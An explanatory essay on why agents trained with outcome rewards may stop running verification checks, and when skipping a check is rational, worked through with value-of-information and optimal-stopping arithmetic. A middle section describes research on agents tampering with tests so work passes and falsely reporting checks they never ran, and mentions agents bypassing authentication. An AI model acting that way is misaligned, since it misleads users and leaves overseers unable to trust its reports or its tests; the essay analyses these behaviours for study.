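# Why outcome-rewarded agents may learn to skip verification, and when skipping is rational

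## What is a verification step, and what does an outcome reward pay for?

AI agents are language models that take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites and placing orders, usually over many steps and with nobody watching each one. A verification step, or check, is an optional action that tests whether a piece of work or a belief is right before the agent relies on it. For example, a coding agent may run a test suite before it hands over its work, reopen a file to confirm that an edit was applied, or look up a function's documentation instead of relying on memory.

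Checks take time and money, and most of them find nothing. Developers often train agents by scoring only the final result of each task, so a check raises the score only when it catches an error that would otherwise have spoiled the result. If errors are rare, training may teach the agent to stop checking. That may be sensible when errors matter little, as in a shopping list, but dangerous when a rare error can do serious damage. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary from machine learning and a little decision theory.

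### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introductory course on the subject, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In a language-model agent, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text based on everything so far. Some pieces of text are commands.

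A rollout, also called an episode or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then assigns the reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle when a valid answer differs from the expected pattern.

Training uses these rewards to adjust the policy. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the basic idea as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher total reward and lowering the probability of actions that lead to lower reward. The reward is usually compared with the policy's own average, and the amount by which an action exceeds that average is its advantage.

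A popular way to estimate the advantage is to let the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way. In the formula that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used, each rollout *i* with reward *r* receives

advantage of rollout *i* = (*r* of rollout *i* − mean *r* of the group) / (standard deviation of *r* in the group)

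Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts, of which 12 succeed and earn 1 while 4 fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a clever diagnosis, a pointless detour and a test run all get +0.58 in a successful attempt. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only statistically, over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that beat the average.

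### Scoring the result or scoring the steps

An outcome reward is a training score based on the final result of a task, while a process reward scores particular steps, such as running a test. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used grade-school arithmetic problems, where the outcome is a final whole number and the process is each line of reasoning. They note that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions, so for an agent the steps can be commands, file edits and test runs.

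For agents, the outcome is a fact about the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent can also do everything properly and still fail to get what the user wanted, for example because the shop has sold out. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends two separate scores, one for how well the agent executed the task and one for whether a reasonable user would consider it done.

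The reverse case, careless work with a good result, matters more for checking. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) notes that grading by final answer gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Likewise, an agent that deploys an untested change gets full reward if the change happens to be right. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that the training algorithm has a complete record of what the agent did, but no labels marking individual steps as correct or incorrect. All evidence about a step must therefore come from its effect on outcomes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, gives one final reward to a whole session of messages and tool calls. It warns that this reward alone can reinforce bad habits, such as repeated or invalid tool calls, whenever the session still ends well,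 and it adds a separate correction for such steps.

Developers like outcome rewards despite these faults, most obviously because they require less human labor. Lightman and colleagues could grade final answers to their mathematics problems by program, but grading the process required people to mark individual steps, and they collected 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions. Outcome rewards are also hard to dispute, because an answer either matches or does not, though *VeriGate* (2026) adds the condition that the grading program must be trustworthy. The usual alternative is a second model trained to score steps, but that model can be biased, or the agent can learn to exploit it. For that reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for both outcomes and steps on its reasoning tasks.

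Another reason to reward outcomes is the hope that agents will find methods their designers did not think of. *DeepSeek-R1* left the reasoning unconstrained on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. Anthropic gives similar advice to people who write tests for agents. Its engineers found it too rigid to require particular tool calls in a particular order, since agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, and they often prefer to grade the result. Likewise, a developer who requires a test after every edit may be requiring unnecessary work if the agent has found an easier way to be sure the edit is correct.

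The research organisation Ought (2022) argued early on for supervising process rather than outcomes, because on long tasks the outcome may not be available and because agents can game outcome measures. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues favour outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback otherwise, which seems about right. Completeness is the harder requirement to meet. For example, a program that checks that a website is up five minutes after a change may be perfectly reliable but still miss damage that first appears in next month's invoices.

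An outcome reward gives no direct credit for a check. The check affects the reward only by changing the final result, which happens when it exposes an error and the agent fixes it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) discusses rules that it calls outcome-neutral, such as verifying a precondition before acting, or respecting business hours when making phone calls. Keeping or breaking such a rule does not determine whether the task succeeds, so an agent cannot learn it from an outcome score. A check is outcome-neutral on runs where the work was already right, but it can determine success or failure on the rest.

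An outcome reward may or may not penalize checking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount for each test or trial run, so each check explicitly lowers the reward. DeepSeek's reward for mathematics covered the correctness and format of the answer, with no penalty per step. Only a cap on the length of each rollout limited how much the model could check.

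### An agent that edits a configuration file

Suppose an agent maintains the configuration file for a web service, which sets the database the service uses, how long it waits for a reply, and how many visitors it admits at once. When a user asks for a change, the agent edits the file. Before deploying the new version, it may run a test that starts a copy of the service with the new settings. Four quantities describe this check.

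The base rate is how often work in a stated class of tasks is wrong before any check. Here it is 2%. The class matters because an average of 2% could combine changes to log messages, which almost never go wrong, with changes to database settings, which often do.

The power of the check is the probability that it exposes an error when there is one, which is 90% here. Power depends on the kind of error as well as on the test. For example, starting a copy of the service will expose a typo that prevents it from starting, but might not expose a waiting time that is valid but far too short.

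The cost of the check is what it uses up, here 1 unit. According to Ding and colleagues, this cost usually consists of fees for model calls, delay, and burden on the user.

The stakes are the loss if an error goes uncaught. The example doesn't specify them, because the same edit could be to a hobbyist's photo page or a hospital's appointment system.

Out of 1,000 edits, then, 20 are wrong. An agent that always tests uses 1,000 units, catching 18 of the bad edits and missing 2. Testing the other 980 changes nothing, assuming for simplicity that the test never rejects a good edit. As Ding and colleagues observe, an agent typically loses less by running a test than by running buggy code. But the test may still not be worth running, because the agent runs it on every edit and only one edit in fifty has a bug. Whether catching 18 errors justifies using 1,000 units depends on how much harm those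 errors would do.

Researchers define checks slightly differently. *ANTE* (2026), a method for training coding agents, labels a step "epistemic" if it runs a check whose result a verifier can evaluate, and "pragmatic" otherwise. Ding and colleagues use a broader category, exploration, which they contrast with committing to an answer. It includes inspecting a data file to learn whether commas or semicolons separate its columns before writing code to load it. The same four quantities apply whether a check tests a belief, as this one does, or finished work, as a test run does.

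### Skipping, and three things that resemble it

An agent skips a check when it deploys without running the test and leaves an accurate record of that. Critics of careless agents often confuse skipping with three other behaviours. The distinction matters because only skipping can be a rational way to save effort.

An empty check has almost no power, meaning that it would pass whether the edit was right or wrong. The agent might confirm that the configuration file exists, or run a test that replaces the real database with a mock, a stand-in programmed to give the right replies. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) draws on research about this problem in coding, including work on over-mocked tests and on agents' difficulty in writing strong tests. An empty check wastes effort because it gives the agent no protection, but it can still satisfy a careless process reward. Anthropic's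 illustrative grading file for a security fix lists the tests that the fix must pass and also requires the agent to call the test-running tool. Running an empty test would satisfy the second requirement.

Tampering means altering the check so that it passes. Uesato and colleagues use the word for agents that corrupt their feedback mechanism to receive positive feedback. In code, some tampering leaves visible traces. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, screened for assertions (lines stating what must be true) that an agent had removed from an existing test file, for new markers that make the test runner skip a test, and for work that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the originals. A missing assertion doesn't prove tampering, because the requirement may have changed. If it was tampering, though, the test is less able to catch errors in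 every later edit, including edits by people who still believe that it catches 90% of them.

An agent that claims to have run a check it never ran has made a false report, whether or not its work is correct. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. By this definition, an agent that reports passing tests without having run any has overclaimed, whatever its intent. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) use a broader term, unfaithful reporting, which covers unsupported claims as well as false ones. Their labelling rules distinguish it from skipping, since a missing test alone does not make a report unfaithful. Anthropic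 similarly separates the two in its list of Claude Opus 4.8's shortcomings relative to human researchers, where "Cheap verification skipped" and "Fabrication" are different tags.

A report that doesn't mention a skipped check is harder to classify. Smyth and colleagues, who study agents that review sets of files, sort reports on incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and explicit overclaims, and they count omissions as misleading. That seems fair when the user asked for the check or would naturally assume it had been done. But an agent that rewords a log message and doesn't mention that it ran no test is probably misleading nobody.

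Most of these differences don't affect an outcome reward. On the 98% of edits that were correct from the start, the service works at the end whether the agent ran a real test, skipped it, ran an empty one, removed the checks from the test file or made up a result. A grader that tests only whether the service works gives all five rollouts the same score.

### Whose costs and whose losses?

Whether skipping a check is rational depends on whose gains and losses are counted. In training, the loss from an uncaught error is the reward the agent would have earned. With a simple pass-or-fail grader, that is one point for both the photo page and the hospital. Checking lowers the score only by the penalty for an extra step, which may be zero. In actual use, the operator of the service pays for the computing, the user waits for the check, and visitors to the site suffer any outage an uncaught error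 causes.

These sums need not agree. Skipping a check can raise the training score and leave the user much worse off. Conversely, an agent that was not penalized for running tests in training may run five of them on a trivial edit, using money the user would rather have kept. Some burdens also fall on people outside the task. The agent in Li and Shi's leading example makes phone calls to settle a client's billing dispute. It may settle the dispute faster by phoning outside business hours or bypassing the bank's authentication steps, which helps the client but burdens other people and puts them at risk.

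The most defensible standard is the interest of the people the agent serves. An agent should run a check when the expected benefit to them exceeds the cost, and skip it otherwise. This can be called calibrated diligence. Some very thorough agents fail this standard, as do some careless ones. People may still disagree about whose losses count. The web service's visitors are presumably among the people served, but the operator pays for the tests and might object to paying to prevent losses that fall on strangers. Someone has to decide how much those losses count before anyone can quantify the stakes.

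## When is a single check worth its cost?

A check is worth running when acting on its result saves more, on average, than the check costs. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) covers how to calculate that saving, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) gives a short general account. Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. If an edit has a 2% chance of being bad, a hospital should pay much more to remove that uncertainty for its appointment system than a hobbyist should for a photo page.

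The calculation compares choosing now with choosing after the check. The value of choosing now is the expected utility (the probability-weighted average benefit) of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. To value choosing later, the agent works out what it would believe after each possible result of the check, which action would then be best, and that action's expected utility. It then averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each result.

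value of information = expected utility of choosing after the check − expected utility of choosing now

The agent should run the check if this difference exceeds the cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two ways to measure the difference. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected increase in utility, and Howard used the most that someone should pay for the information. The two measures agree for anyone who cares only about average gains and losses, and the example below assumes that the agent does.

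### The rule for one check

An agent is about to deploy an edit to a web service's configuration file. The edit is wrong with probability *p*, and deploying a wrong edit would cause the service's users a loss of *S* units (the stakes). If the agent deploys without testing, the expected loss is *p* × *S*.

Suppose instead that it runs a test with power *d*, fixes any error that the test exposes, and deploys everything else. A loss now occurs only when the edit is wrong and the test misses the error, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *S*. The saving is *p* × *d* × *S*. (If fixing an error is expensive, the cost of the fix should come off the stakes.)

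Tests also reject good work. If a test does this to a fraction *f* of good edits, and each false alarm wastes *a* units of effort, false alarms cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a* on average. With *c* as the cost of running the test, the rule is:

run the check if *p* × *d* × *S* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*

In the running example, 2% of edits are wrong, and the test catches 90% of errors and costs 1 unit. If we ignore false alarms for now, the test is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.36 units when the stakes are 20 units, so the agent should skip it. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.4 units. When the stakes are 100 units, the test is worth 1.8 units, and the agent should run it. The test breaks even at stakes of 1 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about 56 units.

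Now suppose the test rejects 5% of good edits, and the agent spends 2 units on each false alarm before finding that nothing is wrong. The results for 1,000 edits with stakes of 100 are as follows.

| What happens | Number of edits | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit is wrong, test catches it | 18 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Edit is wrong, test misses it | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Edit is right, test passes it | 931 | 0 | 0 |
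| Edit is right, test rejects it | 49 | 0 | 98 |
| Cost of running the test | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,298 |

Testing still saves about 0.7 units per edit, and the break-even stakes rise only to 61. But 49 of the 67 alarms are false. An agent that judged the test by how often its alarms were real would probably rate it poorly, even though the 18 real alarms are enough to make testing worthwhile.

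### Checks that cannot change the next action

The value of information from a check is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the check showed, because choosing after the check is then no better than choosing now. This is true of a check that always passes, or of proofreading an email that has already been sent. It is also true of a powerful test if the agent has decided to deploy regardless of the result.

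Low stakes can also make a test worthless, even if running it uses no resources. In the example with false alarms, an alarm means a real error only 27% of the time. If the stakes are below about 5.4 units, investigating alarms loses more than it saves, so a sensible agent would ignore them.

A check can also lose nearly all its value when stakes are very high. The rule above assumes that the agent would otherwise deploy the edit. Suppose it could instead send the edit to an engineer, who charges 10 units and catches every error, and again ignore false alarms. With stakes of 1,000, deploying untested has an expected loss of 20, so an agent without a test should pay for the engineer. With the test, it can deploy any edit that passes, at an expected loss of 2. The test is therefore worth 8 units, rather than the 18 given by the simple rule. With stakes of 10,000, even an edit that passes has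 an expected loss of about 20, so the agent should still send it to the engineer. The test then saves only the engineer's fee on the 1.8% of edits it catches, an average of 0.18 units, which is less than the test's cost of 1 unit.

A fact can also be important but not worth looking up, because learning it wouldn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy maker whose records contain out-of-date ingredient prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same. Correcting the price of maltose changes the blend. A planner who only has to choose a blend therefore needs to ask only about maltose, but someone forecasting profit should ask about both.

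### When the evidence is free

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The paper also notes that Good drew on the work of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

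Someone who looks before deciding can pick the best action for each result of the check, while someone who doesn't look must pick one action to cover every result. The person who looks can still pick the same action every time, so looking first does no worse on average, and does strictly better unless a single action is best after every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately must produce at least as much as the best uniform regime.

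Good's theorem concerns averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* sets out the conditions the theorem depends on. The information must be true and free to obtain, and learning it must not change what the outcomes are worth. The available actions must not influence the facts in question. The reasoner must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update by conditionalization, which means that after each result it adopts exactly the probabilities it had previously assigned conditional on that result.

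Philosophers have found exceptions by relaxing nearly all of these:

- Information can spoil the outcome. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a reader who learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Schwarz also describes choices in which a predictor has arranged the prizes according to whether the chooser will look.
- Observation can be inexact. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, adapts Ahmed and Salow's example of an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of four directions. A glance narrows the answer to the true position and its two neighbours. If the true position is odd, both neighbours are even, so the glance makes "even" look twice as likely as "odd". Someone who then bets at suitable odds always loses, and would have done better not to look.
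- Some theories of rational choice allow people to dislike risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids. Ye gives a choice between two lotteries in which such a person should refuse a free clue, because the clue would tempt them into the riskier lottery.
- A person may have only vague probabilities, such as "between 10% and 40%". Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to such people under the plausible existing decision theories.

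Neth adds that a reasoner who might update wrongly can be right to refuse free evidence. This exception seems more relevant to AI agents than the others. If the test with false alarms were free and the stakes were 2 units, an ideal agent would ignore the alarms and lose nothing. An agent that treated every alarm as proof of an error would save 0.036 units per edit on average but lose 0.098 to false alarms, so the free test would leave it worse off. Neth also points out that Good's argument does not work for someone deciding whether another person should learn more before choosing. Developers are in roughly that position when they decide whether an agent should check.

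Despite these exceptions, the theorem is a useful guide to ordinary checks. A good argument for skipping a check must normally rest on the resources it uses, or on a specific reason to think that the agent will handle the result badly. It is not enough that the check will probably pass, since it may still be worth the resources.

### The error probability for this task

The *p* in the rule is the probability that this particular edit is wrong, given everything the agent can see. Using the average error rate across tasks instead can lead the agent to skip a worthwhile check or run an unnecessary one.

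Suppose the 1,000 edits consist of 800 changes to log messages, of which 2 are wrong, and 200 changes to database settings, of which 18 are wrong. The average error rate is still 2%, but the rate is 0.25% for log messages and 9% for database settings. With stakes of 50 and no false alarms, an agent that used the average would value the test at 0.9 units and never run it. But the test is worth about 0.11 units on a log message and 4.05 on a database setting, so testing only the database edits would save 610 units net. With stakes of 100, an agent that used the average would test everything and save 800 units net, but testing only the database edits would save 1,420.

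Hosiasson used a face-down playing card to discuss why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. As Torsell recounts, someone who knows only that the card came from a full pack should give a probability of 3/13 that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king). If a closer look at the back reveals a mark, and only 1/5 of marked cards are court cards, the probability becomes 1/5. Both figures are correct relative to the evidence behind them, but Good's theorem gives a reason to prefer the second. Good treated consulting the evidence one already has as an observation, which an ideal reasoner should make if it takes almost no effort. An agent that has just edited a file already knows which settings it changed and whether it was guessing at a parameter's name, and it can use those clues with almost no effort.

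The agent must also turn the clues into a reasonably accurate probability of error. If it estimates a 1% chance that an edit is wrong when the true figure is 2%, its break-even stakes double from 56 to 111, and it will skip worthwhile tests when the stakes fall between those values. An agent that overestimates the chance of error will run tests that aren't worthwhile.

### Language models that weigh the value of a question

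Researchers have tried this calculation with language models, mostly to decide whether to ask the user a question. A question checks the agent's belief about what the user wants, and its main cost is the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that applies the general formula directly. The language model states a probability for each thing the user might want and proposes questions. It then predicts the answers and estimates how each would change its beliefs. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed cost, and acts once no question's value does.

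Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both 2025 models, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with asking no questions, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

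One pair of tasks isolates the effect of stakes. A correct guess among 100 animals earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis among 15 diseases earned 10, with the same penalty for each question asked. In the paper's worked example, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information agent reached the same answer after 8. On the diagnosis, the confidence-based agent stopped after 9 questions and was wrong, while the other agent asked 13 and was right. A single chosen example proves little about how often this happens, but it does show that a confidence threshold that ignores stakes can lead an agent to ask too many questions when little is at stake and too few when more is.

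Dong and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash on the two guessing tasks, varying the penalty for each question it asked. The scores below combine both tasks and equal total reward minus the penalties.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
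| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method had its largest lead, 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. That figure may be too high, since the paper's appendix gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model and cost. In the bottom row, the method did worse than an agent that never asks. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The formula seems sound, so the result suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found the model's stated probabilities reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses.

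Tang and colleagues measured whether newer models ask about the right things. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some incomplete records. A simulated human operator knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects. A mathematical solver scores each plan from 0 (the best possible plan) to 1 (a plan that nobody could carry out).

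The solver also calculates a regret for each missing fact. It scores each plan on two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without, and picks the plan whose worse score is best. That worse score is the regret. A regret of zero means that one plan is best in both versions, so asking cannot improve the decision. Unlike the value of information, regret ignores how likely the fact is to hold, so a fact with high regret may still be too improbable to be worth asking about.

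Tang and colleagues tested whether agents can tell useful facts from useless ones. They paired many relevant facts with "twins", facts of the same form about another object that don't change the best plan. In one task, the best plan depends on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline.

When the four models tested had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked for 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the twins. On 17 larger tasks it asked more questions, about 11 per task, but it asked for 24% of the relevant facts and 21% of the twins, a smaller gap. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. These models can usually solve a problem when it is fully stated, but they are much worse at working out which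 missing fact would change their answer. An agent with that weakness could follow the one-check rule and still run the wrong checks.

The vehicle task also shows that the value of a question depends on what the agent already knows. The regret of not knowing vehicle 1's return time is 0.353 for an agent with only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. For the 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141. An agent that valued each question separately would see no reason to ask about the ride limit, even though its final plan may depend on it.

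## When should an agent stop checking and act?

An agent that has run one check can usually run another, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The rule for a single check compares the resources the check uses with the losses it prevents, but leaves out what the agent might do afterwards. Optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop gathering evidence and act, includes those later choices.

### Acting now or testing again

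The theory rests on a recursive equation, which Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, writes for any procedure that spends resources before making one final decision. Let V(*b*) be the lowest total of expected losses and checking costs that the agent can achieve when its current belief is *b*. Then:

V(*b*) = the smaller of (expected loss from acting now) and (cost of the best next check + average V of the beliefs it may lead to)

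V appears on both sides because the agent faces the same choice again after the check. If the number of checks is limited, the agent can solve the equation by working backwards from the last one. It has to act after that check, which determines V at that point. That value determines V one check earlier, and so on.

Consider again the agent that edits a web service's configuration file and gets 2% of its edits wrong. Suppose it can run a series of independent tests, each of which uses 1 unit of resources, catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of good edits. For simplicity, suppose also that when a test rejects an edit, the agent can find out whether the edit is wrong, and fix it if so, without using more resources. Then only edits that pass can still be wrong.

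Of 1,000 edits, 2 wrong ones and 931 right ones pass the first test. A pass therefore cuts the error probability from 2% to 2/933, or about 0.21%. A second pass cuts it to about 0.02%.

| Passes so far | Error probability | Expected loss if deployed, stakes of 100 | Expected loss if deployed, stakes of 1,000 | Stakes at which another test breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.00 | 20.00 | 56 |
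| 1 | 0.21% | 0.21 | 2.14 | 518 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 4,915 |

With stakes of 1,000, the calculation starts from the bottom row and works backward. After two passes, deploying has an expected loss of 0.23 units, so a third test, which would add 1 unit, is not worth running. After one pass, deploying has an expected loss of 2.14. Testing again adds 1 unit and leaves an average loss of 0.21, a total of 1.21, so the agent should test again. Before any test, deploying has an expected loss of 20, while testing brings the total down to 2.13. So the agent should test first and stop after two passes. With stakes of 100, the expected loss after one pass is less than the 1 unit another test would add, so the agent should stop there.

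Each passed test divides the odds of an error by about 9.5, so the stakes must rise nearly tenfold to justify one more test. Even if the stakes vary a thousandfold between tasks, the right number of tests varies by only about three.

### Wald's two thresholds

When alarms carry no penalty, the agent only has to decide when the risk is low enough to deploy. If an alarm leaves it unsure, it must also decide when to give up on an edit. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War. *Sequential Analysis*, a review of the field, traces his solution to demands for more efficient testing of anti-aircraft gunnery. Wald published the method, now known as the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

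Suppose the stakes are 100, and the agent can either deploy an edit or discard it and start again, which wastes 20 units if the edit was right. The odds of an error start at 1 to 49. A wrong edit passes a test 10% of the time and a right one 95% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and each failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Solving the recursive equation for these figures gives two thresholds for the probability of error, about 1.3% and 92%. The agent deploys below the lower threshold, discards above the upper one, and keeps testing in between.

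| Results so far | Error probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Test |
| Pass | 0.21% | Deploy |
| Alarm | 27% | Test again |
| Alarm, pass | 3.7% | Test again |
| Alarm, pass, pass | 0.4% | Deploy |
| Alarm, alarm | 87% | Test again |
| Alarm, alarm, alarm | 99% | Discard |

An agent that discarded every edit after a single alarm would lose an average of 14.6 units per discarded edit, because 73% of those edits are right. Running one more test before deciding whether to discard the edit reduces the average loss to 4.4 units, counting the test itself.

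*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's course notes on optimal stopping, shows why there are exactly two thresholds. The expected loss from acting now, plotted against the probability of error, looks like a tent. It is zero at both ends, where the agent is certain, and highest where deploying and discarding are equally bad. V cannot rise above the tent, because the agent can always act now. V is also concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, for a reason that resembles Good's theorem. An agent that learned for free which of two starting beliefs applied would do at least as well as one that had to work from their average. A concave curve under a tent can touch it only along one stretch at each end, and the agent should stop on those stretches.

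Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, whichever hypothesis is true, this test needs no more observations on average than any other test with equal or lower error rates.

### Which check should come first?

Wald's method repeats one kind of observation, but agents often choose among checks that differ in effort and likely usefulness. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She pays a fee to open each box and can open as many as she likes, but she can keep only one prize.

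In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, saves more on average and never fails, yet the company should research omega first. The original example includes delays and interest, which Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out. The solution then has three steps:

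1. Give each box a reservation price, *z*. This is the guaranteed prize at which Pandora would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. It is the value at which the cost of opening equals the average amount by which the contents exceed *z*. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), so *z* is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − *z*), so *z* is 140.
2. Open the box with the highest reservation price.
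3. Stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. If the company starts with alpha, it will want to research omega whatever it finds, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's reservation price. If it starts with omega and succeeds, it can skip alpha.

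A reservation price does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, so alpha's would still be 70 if its worse result were 0 instead of 55. Long shots are therefore often worth trying early in a search. When every success yields the same prize, Weitzman's rule reduces to trying the option with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. For example, an agent tracing a crash should read a log that costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of revealing the cause before it runs a 5-unit test with a 60% chance.

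In Weitzman's problem, Pandora has to open a box before taking its prize, whereas an agent can deploy an edit it hasn't tested. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) studies the version in which she may take a box unopened. Reservation prices then no longer determine the best order. In one example with three boxes, the best strategy opens C first, and what is in C determines whether A or B should come next. Beyhaghi and Cai's survey covers a proof that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it. But the survey also reports that the best strategy among those that decide in advance which boxes to inspect before taking them always achieves at least 80% of the best possible value.

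### Tests that share a blind spot

The calculation for two passes depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose both tests start the service with an empty database, so neither can detect a waiting time that is too short for real queries. If this accounts for every error the first test misses, the second test misses them all too. Out of 1,000 edits, 2 wrong ones then pass both tests instead of 0.2, and the probability of error after two passes is about 0.23% instead of 0.02%. That is slightly higher than after one pass, because the second test rejects some good edits but none of the remaining bad ones.

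With stakes of 1,000, the second test would waste about 0.93 units per edit. False confidence could lead to larger losses. Suppose the stakes are 10,000 and a review by an engineer uses 10 units and finds any error. An agent that assumes the tests are independent will estimate the expected loss after two passes at 2.3 units and deploy the edit. The true expected loss is about 23 units, so the agent should have requested the review.

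Partial overlap in what the tests miss also matters. Suppose each test catches 90% of all errors, but 5% of errors are invisible to both, and the tests catch the rest independently. About 1.05 wrong edits per 1,000 then survive both tests, five times as many as the agent would expect if it assumed the tests were fully independent. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce this below 1 per 1,000, because they would miss the same 5% of errors.

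A second test should therefore catch errors the first one misses, even if it catches fewer overall. After one pass at stakes of 1,000, a test that catches half of the remaining errors is worth 1.07 units, just enough to justify running it. Repeating a test that catches 90% of all errors is worth nothing if it catches none of the remaining ones.

Theory gives little help in choosing among correlated checks. Weitzman excluded correlated boxes and expected the best strategy for them to be very complicated, though he thought it plausible that Pandora should favour a box whose contents reveal something about the others. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later result showing that, when prizes are correlated, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would achieve.

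### Looking only one check ahead

An agent can avoid solving the recursive equation by assuming that its next check will be the last. This myopic rule can make the agent stop too early, because two checks may be valuable together even if neither is worth doing alone.

With independent tests, alarms that cost nothing, stakes of 10,000 and an engineer who charges 10 units, a single test is again not worth running, because the agent would still pay the engineer after a pass. The test would save only 0.67 units in fees on average. After two passes, the expected loss from deploying is only 2.3 units, so the agent can deploy without the engineer. A plan to run up to two tests costs 3.9 units per edit in total, and a plan to run up to three costs 3.0. A myopic agent never runs the first test, so it spends 10 units on every edit, more than three times as much as it needs to.

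*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the next chapter of Ferguson's notes, gives an even simpler example. Someone can stop now for a payoff of 1, after one step for 0, or after two steps for 2. If they follow the myopic rule, they compare only the first two payoffs, so they stop now and miss the payoff of 2.

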